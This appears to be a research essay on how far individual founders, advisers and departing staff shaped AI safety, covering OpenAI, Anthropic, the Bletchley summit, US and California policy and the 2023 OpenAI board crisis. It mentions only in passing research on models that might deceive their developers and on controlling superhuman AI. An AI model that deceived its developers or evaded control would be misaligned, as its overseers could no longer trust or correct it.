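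Musk also said in January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged with Tesla. He was badly wrong, even though he had helped choose its staff and followed its work for two years, which made his judgement about as well informed as an early judgement of a company can be. Funders who hope to recognise the decisive people in advance will usually know much less than he did.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026). It also did not need to decide who made OpenAI possible, so the verdict supports neither side's version of the founding.

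### Anthropic

Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic around the start of 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. The Next Web's *“They stole a charity.” “He didn’t get his way.”* attributes their departure to concerns about safety. Dario Amodei has said more mildly that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own. Hagey also describes personal friction with Altman and Brockman. The seven might have stayed under different management if friction was the main cause, but if it was safety, they would probably have left as soon as OpenAI turned to selling products.

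Anthropic's early money came largely from people who already worried about AI. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in May 2021, which Moskovitz joined. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of a cryptocurrency exchange who later went to prison for fraud, led another of $580 million. Ordinary investors were also funding language models. Cohere, which former Google researchers had started without a comparable mission, raised $40 million in September 2021 and $125 million the following February. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped to create GPT-3, so they could surely have raised as much as Cohere. Without the investors who cared about safety, Anthropic would probably still have existed, but with less money for its first two years and more pressure to sell a product.

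If the seven had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its best builders of large models, and its safety staff would have had powerful allies during the board crisis of 2023. It would also have had one fewer competitor. Mallaby recounts that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back, and this caution did not prevent the rumour from hurrying OpenAI. Without Anthropic, ChatGPT might have appeared some months later.

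Anthropic also set an example for its rivals in September 2023, when it published a policy that requires stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because an independent testing group had helped develop the idea and the British government was asking companies for such policies. Its example may have led its rivals to publish their policies a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

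### Companies without these founders

Google would almost certainly have built advanced AI without any of these people. In a July 2017 email to Musk and Brockman, Sutskever, whom Musk called critical to OpenAI's success, wrote that history suggested researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's own research group, had about 100,000 graphics processors and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600.

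But Google was slow to use its own research. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017 and had built a capable chatbot by 2020, but the company did not release it. DeepMind underestimated the value of scale in about 2019 and, according to *The Infinity Machine*, fell behind for a while. OpenAI's founders bet on scale with far less money. Without them, capable chatbots would probably have reached the public a year or two later, even if the underlying research had been delayed less.

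It is harder to say whether the leading companies would have had safety teams. One clue comes from companies with other origins. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven developers on safety:

| Developer | Origin | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founded in the name of safety | C+ |
| OpenAI | Founded in the name of safety | C |
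| Google DeepMind | Legg and Hassabis's company, merged with Google Brain | C− |
| xAI | Founded by Musk after years of public warnings | D |
| Meta | Social media company | D |
| Zhipu AI | Chinese university spin-off | F |
| DeepSeek | Chinese investment fund's laboratory | F |

The order is only weak evidence that the founders mattered, although it is what one would expect if they did. The graders care about the same dangers as the founders and give marks for publishing safety documents, which companies from this movement are more likely to do. Zhipu and DeepSeek also work under a different government. xAI does not fit the pattern well, because few people had warned about AI more loudly than Musk, yet his company did no better than Meta. At the trial he agreed that for-profit AI companies create a safety risk and that xAI was one of them. A founder's worry does not seem to be enough unless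 colleagues share it.

Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people work on safety there. Their tasks include training models to answer properly and monitoring how customers use them. Any company with millions of customers would want much of that work, so Google would have had a safety department whatever its founders believed. But Google would have had less reason to study whether a model might deceive its own developers. Without the three founding groups, companies would probably have done less research of that kind and started it several years later.

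Suppose there was a 20% chance that DeepMind would never have started without Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel at the party, a 60% chance that nobody would have started OpenAI without DeepMind, and a 90% chance that Anthropic would not exist without OpenAI. These are guesses, and the first may be too high, given how determined Hassabis was to meet Thiel. The chance that all three companies depended on the introduction is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 11%. Even in that case, Google and Facebook would have had their laboratories.

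### Safer leaders or a faster race

Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a catastrophe. Hassabis hoped to gather the best AI developers into one team that could proceed carefully, and Mallaby describes OpenAI's arrival as the Fall that ended this hope. Stuart Russell told the court that the "winner take all" struggle between companies is itself a threat to humanity, though Musk's side was paying him $5,000 an hour to testify.

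Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer is not convinced, and points out that the book shows Altman and Musk starting one for reasons that had nothing to do with China, even though people now often cite China as the reason a race cannot stop. Rival countries have also cooperated on nuclear weapons while on worse terms than America and China are now. But Hassabis's single team was never a very likely alternative. Facebook and Google were already competing for the same researchers in 2014, and Zuckerberg had just failed to buy DeepMind.

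The founders defend their work by arguing that somebody was going to build AGI, so it had better be somebody careful. Altman made this argument in his first email to Musk. It is the old argument for taking a harmful job because someone else would do it anyway. Its particular weakness here is that the founders of each new company could say the race was already under way, even though starting the company made the race harder to slow. Musk and Altman used the argument against Google, Anthropic's founders believed they could do better than OpenAI, and Musk then started xAI to compete with both.

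Whether the founders did good overall depends on how far careful leaders can act on their caution while competing. Suppose the chance of disaster would have been 20% if less careful companies had led and AI had arrived a year later. If AI arriving a year earlier multiplies that risk by 1.1 and having careful leaders multiplies it by 0.8, the risk becomes 17.6%, and the founders did good. If competition forces careful leaders to behave like everyone else, the second factor is 1, the risk becomes 22%, and the founders did harm. Nobody knows either factor well enough to say whether the founders did good or harm.

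The events around ChatGPT's release support the pessimists. In an October 2022 email that Willison (2026) quotes, Altman told OpenAI's board that one of its plans would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make new efforts harder to fund, which is how an ordinary competitor thinks. OpenAI released ChatGPT within two months, and Hassabis later told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Anthropic held back a finished product in 2022, the clearest case of a founder giving up an advantage for safety, but OpenAI's release came within months. So far the founders' caution has more visibly affected what their companies study and publish than how fast they move.

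## Individual advisers to governments

The study of national leaders' deaths found no detectable effect on economic growth in democracies. This suggests that a well-placed adviser in a democracy does not matter more than the head of an AI laboratory, even though governments, unlike founders, can restrain every AI company at once. Since 2023 several governments have adopted AI safety policies that observers trace to one or two people. Some of those governments have since lost power, which gives a rough test of how much their advisers changed.

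### Britain and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that relied on existing regulators and said little about catastrophic risk. By November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and created an institute to test advanced models.

Two technology investors did much of the work of setting up the UK government's taskforce on advanced AI models. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, helped design it that spring, according to the profile *Matt Clifford*. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair it, two months after he wrote in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". In its notice *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised him the same delegated authority as the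 Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, so that he could make decisions quickly. He used that authority to hire researchers whom the civil service would have struggled to attract, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind.

Clifford and a former senior official, Jonathan Black, prepared the summit. Permanent civil servants were involved too. A week after the summit, Clifford and Emran Mian, the official in charge of digital technologies, gave evidence on it to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

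Britain would probably have done something about AI in 2023 without Clifford or Hogarth. ChatGPT had put AI on the front pages, Hinton had just left Google to warn about it, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in May. In June the former party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague made their own proposal for a national AI laboratory.

Sunak looks harder to replace. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited him with attempting global leadership, though critics disliked the narrow guest list and the attention to doom. After the summit, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged it a success that voters were unlikely to notice. If so, Sunak was not simply following public demand, and another prime minister might have held a trade fair instead.

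The summit's immediate results were modest. AI companies agreed to give governments early access to their models, but *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) found few details of the agreement. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, however, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety.

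### Places without such advisers

China and the European Union had no adviser who stands out as Clifford and Hogarth do in Britain, yet both went further than Britain in regulating AI by law. This is some evidence that the two men were not decisive, but neither comparison is exact. From August 2023 China required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, but its rules were mostly about political content and social stability and did little about the dangers that worried Hogarth. The European Union agreed in December 2023 on binding duties for the developers of the most powerful models, but the Future of Life Institute had lobbied for such duties since 2021.

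Britain differed in having a large technical team inside government that could test models itself. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others later set up institutes, but they were following the British and American example, so their institutes are not evidence that the idea would have arisen without it.

France is a better comparison because it inherited the same series of summits. President Emmanuel Macron's government hosted the February 2025 meeting, called it the AI Action Summit, and focused mostly on investment and public benefits. The host's aims seem to have set the agenda, although enthusiasm for regulation had also cooled by then.

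### Bengio's international report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the science of AI safety, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. He had started treating the risk as urgent only that year. According to IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*, the report was to be the first from Britain's new AI safety institute. The full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, had 96 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. It reviews the evidence but makes no policy recommendations.

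Someone else would probably have produced a similar report. In 2018, France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and in August 2025 the UN voted to create its own scientific panel. If the UN panel shows when a report would have come without Bletchley, the summit brought it forward by about two years. Bengio's part in that is smaller, because Britain could have asked Stuart Russell or a committee instead. His scientific standing made the report harder to dismiss, and a chair who worried less about AI might have given less space to the possibility of people losing control of it. The report's effect on any particular law is hard to find.

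### Biden's order and Christiano's post

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, led the work, and Ben Buchanan, a former Georgetown University researcher, was a central adviser. Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organisation, helped draft the reporting rules. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had previously worked in Biden's White House.

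Most of Biden's executive order on AI dealt with subjects other than AI safety, such as discrimination, privacy, jobs and visas for skilled workers. His staff had been working on several of these before ChatGPT appeared, so he would almost certainly have issued an order even if no one from AI safety had been involved. The reporting threshold is the part that most plausibly depended on people from AI safety.

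Two days later the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In April 2024 Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests for dangerous abilities in advanced models. VentureBeat had reported that some of the agency's staff opposed his appointment because of his links to effective altruism. Few people could have matched his experience, since a team at the nonprofit he founded had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. But the institute's director was Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser. In August 2024 the institute secured access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already inclined to grant it.

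Christiano had also sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, alongside Bengio and Clifford. Governments that wanted this expertise in 2023 kept turning to the same few people. This is good evidence that advice was concentrated, but it may also mean that officials had not looked far for other advisers.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, five months before Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his AI adviser. This timing weakens the claim in The Week's *AI* that the repeal was due to Sacks's advice.

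### What survived a change of government

| Measure | What happened when power changed hands |
|---|---|
| British institute | Labour won the 2024 election, kept Hogarth as chair and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Labour kept paying for it, and a second edition appeared in February 2026 |
| Biden's executive order | Trump revoked it on his first day |
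| US AI Safety Institute | Trump's officials took "safety" out of its name but kept it testing models |

The organisations with staff and a budget outlasted the order, which was revoked with a signature. An adviser who wants a lasting effect may therefore do better to recruit a capable team than to win a strongly worded instruction. But an organisation can survive while its purpose changes. The American institute has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

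### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm helped write the bill and campaigned for it as one of its sponsors.

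OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress. Polls mostly found that Californians supported it, although opponents complained that the questions were slanted. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and applied to them whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes.

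Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group nevertheless recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener put much of this advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 left out SB 1047's compulsory audits and its rules on liability for catastrophes.

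Hendrycks's organisation was not among the main sponsors of SB 53, so it was replaceable by then, although SB 53 owed a good deal to the fight over SB 1047. Wiener's influence is harder to judge. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, won a similar law there in December 2025, which suggests that another politician would have taken up the cause within a year or two, but Bores had SB 1047 to copy. Wiener's persistence probably led to such laws passing sooner, while the companies and Newsom had more influence over how strict they were.

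### The White House changes course

The second Trump administration is a useful test because it began by rejecting the whole agenda. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end Biden's measures on advanced models, and that his July 2025 action plan treated AI as a race with China. If such a government later adopted safety measures, it was responding either to someone's persuasion or to events.

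In spring 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because criminals might exploit its hacking abilities. Developments Today's *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them* treats this decision as the apparent turning point. By early May, the White House was considering government checks on new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models.

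Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order hours before the ceremony on 21 May, after phone calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Sacks had left his White House post but could still reach the president directly. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* recounts that senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a policy indefinitely. He signed a revised version on 2 June that gave the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in the earlier draft. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the scheme as voluntary and the text as otherwise largely similar to a leaked draft.

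The effect of personal influence is unusually clear in this case. Three of the best-connected men in American technology delayed the order by 12 days and cut the review period by two-thirds, but they could not stop the order.

In mid-September, Trump was still dismissing fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", as Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. But his officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

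Mark Zuckerberg was the main author of Trump's AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the meeting. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. The pledge has no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

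The man who drafted the accord had therefore helped to block the order in May, and he was not part of the AI safety community. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) names the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the officials who encouraged some oversight. Neither came from AI safety. The accord's contents are more closely tied to the field, since people in AI safety had been calling for outside evaluation and stronger boards for years.

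Events explain the change of course better than advisers do. The president and most of his circle were the same in 2025 and 2026, but the models had become much more dangerous. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) presents the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Public opinion also helped. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) noted in May that many of Trump's supporters favoured regulation.

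Sacks gave up his full-time role not long before Mythos appeared, so the effects of the change in adviser and the change in technology are hard to separate. Mythos also alarmed Washington partly because Anthropic's leaders withheld it and explained why. A company less interested in safety might have released such a model quietly, and the government might have reacted only after a serious attack. People in AI safety seem to have influenced this administration more through their actions at a company than through any advice they gave.

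Zuckerberg's part shows why the size of someone's influence has to be judged separately from its value. He drafted a safety agreement, which weakened American policy if officials would otherwise have written something tougher, but strengthened it if Trump would otherwise have accepted nothing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's task force has since set a deadline for hiring external auditors, so the accord has had some effect. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Wiles, who has now left her post, the White House's undisputed organiser of AI policy over the preceding eight months. Whether the policy weakens without her will be better evidence of her importance than anything written while she was there.

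The episode also suggests that the advisers of 2023 may have brought government testing forward by about 30 months. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes in November 2023, and by May 2026 an American government hostile to the idea was signing new testing agreements. The gain could be greater, because Trump's officials used an institute that Biden's had already built and might have needed another year or more to create one.

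### Staff whom donors paid for

In October 2023 Politico described a network of AI policy staff in Washington whose salaries came from outside the government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, was paying for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that one wealthy donor's worries were drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Some also suspected that licensing advanced models, which several people in the network supported, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy's links to both companies made this suspicion easier to believe.

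Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, and that the offices choose their fellows and direct their work. Defenders add that Congress has relied on outside fellowships for decades because it cannot afford enough technical staff. That December, Politico itself reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows in Congress. Industry has also spent far more on politics. Basu describes a midterm election campaign of more than $100 million that had Sacks's blessing and was meant to support Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules.

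The reply does not fully answer the criticism, because a funder can shape a debate without giving instructions, by choosing which experts can afford to work in government. But the network achieved little in Congress, which passed no law on advanced models in 2023 or 2024 despite the fellows. It had more success with the executive branch, but the reporting rules that RAND staff helped to write there lasted less than 15 months.

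If the critics are right that the network mattered, its individual members probably mattered less, because a programme that can place dozens of people with similar training can replace any one of them. Most of the influence then belongs to whoever designed and funded the programme.

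## What happened when central figures left

Resignations and dismissals also show how an organisation copes without someone, but they are weaker evidence than deaths because people usually leave when something is already changing. If a researcher resigns because her company has stopped funding her project, anyone who blames her resignation for the project's end will overrate how much it depended on her. If a founder trains a successor for a year before leaving, people may underrate the founder's importance, because a smooth handover doesn't show what a sudden loss would have done.

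People who leave also keep working. Suppose ten researchers produce 100 units of work a year. Six move to a rival, where they produce 8 units each, and the four who stay produce 5 each. Their original employer's annual output falls by 80 units, but the field's falls by only 32. Key-person dependence, the degree to which an organisation or project fails or changes course when one person leaves, can therefore be high for an employer even when the departure does the field very little harm.

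### Five days without Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and Brockman left with him. The board had six members including those two, and the other four voted 4–0 for the removal, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The removal needed all four votes, so any one of them could have prevented it. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that the process began when Sutskever, another of the four, confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, and at other directors' request he wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

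Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave, and within days 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. Sutskever signed it too. He testified that unless he switched sides "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026). He also owned a stake in OpenAI, now worth about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason to save it. Altman returned after five days.

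Nobody knows how many of the 738 would have left. Signing carried little risk, colleagues could see who had not signed, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But the threat was believable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he feared staff would leave en masse. Microsoft had the legal work for a new subsidiary done within 24 hours and estimated that matching everyone's pay and shares would cost nearly $25 billion, according to American Bazaar. Toner told the court that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threats much more credible and changed the board's view of how best to serve OpenAI's mission, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

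The board's mistakes could also explain why the dismissal failed. According to WIRED, Sutskever blamed his colleagues' haste and inexperience and some poor legal advice. The directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or consulted Microsoft, as Field and Lopatto (2026) noted during Toner's testimony. Nadella could not get a clear explanation from them. The board also had no successor ready. It named two interim chiefs in three days and discussed merging with Anthropic and putting Dario Amodei in charge. The episode is therefore good evidence that nobody could replace Altman over a weekend without giving reasons. A board that had published its case and lined up a successor might have kept many more staff.

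If Altman had stayed away, much of OpenAI's work would probably have moved to Microsoft. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". The nonprofit board would have kept its legal powers over OpenAI, but most of the staff it was supposed to oversee would have worked for Microsoft, which answers to shareholders.

Altman's absence was too short to affect OpenAI's output, and the company roughly doubled its staff over the next year. Toner, her colleague Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, however, left the board permanently. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible replacements and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. He testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". After the crisis, OpenAI had the same chief executive and a board much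 less likely to dismiss him over safety.

Musk's exit in 2018 went differently. He was OpenAI's largest donor, and Altman testified that people doubted whether it could raise money without him, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said the departure improved morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman had a strong incentive to play down Musk's importance in court, but OpenAI did raise money without him. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft made the first of three investments totaling $13 billion. That was many times what Musk had donated, but Microsoft wanted rights to the technology and a financial return.

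### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research but left for Anthropic that August.

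The team's troubles began before Leike and Sutskever left, so its end is weaker evidence of dependence on two people than it appears. Leike wrote on leaving that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled for months to get computing power. Former staff told *Fortune* that the team never received the share it was promised. Sutskever had lost his board seat six months before he left. If both men had stayed, the team would have kept its name for longer, but it probably still wouldn't have gained the resources it needed.

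The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, tested whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one. It had twelve authors, and nine of them are easy to follow:

| Authors | Where they went |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Pavel Izmailov | Anthropic, in Izmailov's case after a spell at xAI |
| Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Manas Joglekar | Stayed at OpenAI and published safety research there in 2025 |
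| Ilya Sutskever | Founded the company Safe Superintelligence |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Started an investment fund, after OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 |

At least seven of the twelve therefore continued in safety research or at a company with a large programme of it. Most of the work continued elsewhere, and some stayed within the same company. When Leike joined Anthropic, he said his new group would pursue the same topics, including using weak models to supervise strong ones.

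The people who left could not take OpenAI's promise of computing power with them, and they lost their say in what OpenAI released. Anyone who expects the most dangerous model to come from OpenAI should count that as a serious loss, even if the research went on just as well at Anthropic, while anyone who expects it to come from Anthropic might count the move as a gain.

OpenAI also closed its "AGI readiness" team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Two closures in six months suggest that OpenAI's safety teams depended on a senior defender. But the closures fit equally well with OpenAI wanting to close the teams and finding it easier once their leaders had left.

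Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, in mid-2025, when he left for Meta, which had tried to buy the company. Sutskever took over and the company carried on. Investors had valued it at $32 billion a few months earlier, before it had any product, so they were presumably betting on Sutskever. His departure would have been a much harder test of whether the company could survive losing a central figure.

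### An institute closes and its staff scatter

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 while its founder, Nick Bostrom, was still its director. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

Researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute went to many different organisations. Nick Bostrom started the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small nonprofit. Anders Sandberg went to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and Toby Ord to another AI governance group in Oxford. Owain Evans founded Truthful AI, a Berkeley group that led the first work on emergent misalignment. The institute's governance researchers had already left in 2021 to form the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, whose founder, Allan Dafoe, went to DeepMind. Avital Balwit, who worked with the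 institute as a student, is now chief of staff at Anthropic and the only person who reports directly to Dario Amodei, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026).

Almost everyone who had been working on AI continued that work elsewhere, often with more money. Research on the institute's other subjects probably suffered more. Few employers will pay a philosopher to spend years on the distant future of civilisation, and an Oxford post gave such work a respectability that a new nonprofit cannot. Young researchers also lost a place to meet people who took these questions seriously, and any harm from that would take years to show. Nobody seems to have compared the group's output before and after the closure. This would be difficult because the hiring freeze had been shrinking the institute for almost four years. The slow decline also gave people time to find new posts, so a sudden closure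 in 2020 would have done more damage.

### A research group that changed leaders

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. The center mainly tested models for dangerous abilities and did mathematical research on how to explain a neural network's behaviour without running it many times. Beth Barnes led the testing work, which became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023. Christiano left in April 2024 for the American government's testing institute, and Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher already on the staff, took over.

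The mathematical research continued in the same direction. In October 2024, for example, Hilton and a colleague published methods for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to show up in ordinary testing. METR became one of the best-known evaluators of advanced models. Neither the center nor METR failed or visibly changed course when Christiano left, even though both were small and young, like the Norwegian firms that suffered most from a founder's death.

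The difference has at least two explanations. Christiano's departure was not a surprise, and both groups already had leaders who knew the work. The center was also independent, so no executive above Hilton could close it the way OpenAI's management had closed Leike's team. Neither explanation shows that Christiano was replaceable in 2021. Hilton inherited a research programme that Christiano had largely designed, and someone else founding a center that year would probably have chosen a different programme.

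### A resignation as a public warning

Some people gain influence by leaving. Hinton's warnings drew far more attention because he had just left Google to make them. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, and that the singer Sheryl Crow joined the discussion.

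The warning had no obvious effect on Anthropic's plans. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company applied in October to sell shares to the public and raised a record $81.3 billion in November. It did tell investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but lawyers would probably have insisted on such a disclosure anyway. The resignation may have had more effect on the public and on politicians, though this would be hard to separate from the effect of that month's security incidents and political events.

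### Who controls Anthropic if its founders leave

Anthropic's founders have written company rules that cover their own departures. They had no extra voting power before the share sale, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

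The share held by Anthropic's seven founders pays them nothing, and they keep its votes even if they give away most of their ordinary shares. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, so four could leave without ending the arrangement (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

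Until then, each departure makes the remaining founders more powerful. Suppose every founder votes yes or no at random. With seven founders, one founder's vote is decisive only when the other six split evenly, which happens 20 times in 64, or about 31% of the time. With three founders, it is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Real founders don't vote at random, and some may vote together. Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister, and if they were among the last three and always agreed, they would control the share.

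The terms also don't give a vote to everyone who was there at the start. Ben Mann left OpenAI with the others and has been at Anthropic since its founding, but he is not one of the seven (Dina 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The seven can name successors in confidential, ranked lists, so outsiders cannot know who might succeed them. OpenAI's founders faced the question of succession in 2017, when they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. By Altman's account, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

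The trust is the main check on Anthropic's founders, but its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and act mainly through the directors they choose (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). On blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust takes charge only once enough founders have left (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also doubts that the trust is really a body for AI safety. If he is right about the founders' power, Anthropic has made a rule of what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman's return depended on the staff siding with him against the people with formal authority.

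### Constraints on paper and in practice

The studies of national leaders suggested that individuals matter most where they control a capable organisation and few people can overrule them. These cases fit that prediction only if we look at who could stop a leader in practice. Altman was tightly constrained on paper in 2023, since he had no controlling shares and the board could dismiss him at any time, but the board could not make the dismissal last. Leike and Sutskever led a well-known team but could not make OpenAI provide the computing power the team needed, and OpenAI continued to release models after they left. Bostrom was free to choose his institute's subjects but could not hire anyone without the faculty's permission.

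The Alignment Research Center fits this pattern less well, because its founder faced few constraints but his departure changed little. As with national leaders, a departure shows how much someone mattered only if the successor has different goals. These are also a few famous cases, and nobody records what happens after most departures in AI safety.

Employees were the strongest constraint in 2023 because OpenAI could not build its models without them, but that may not last. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A company that needs fewer people has less to fear if they threaten to leave. Its board could more easily dismiss a popular chief executive, its chief executive could more easily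 ignore the staff, and whoever held the formal votes would matter more than in 2023.

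## How few people decide where the money goes

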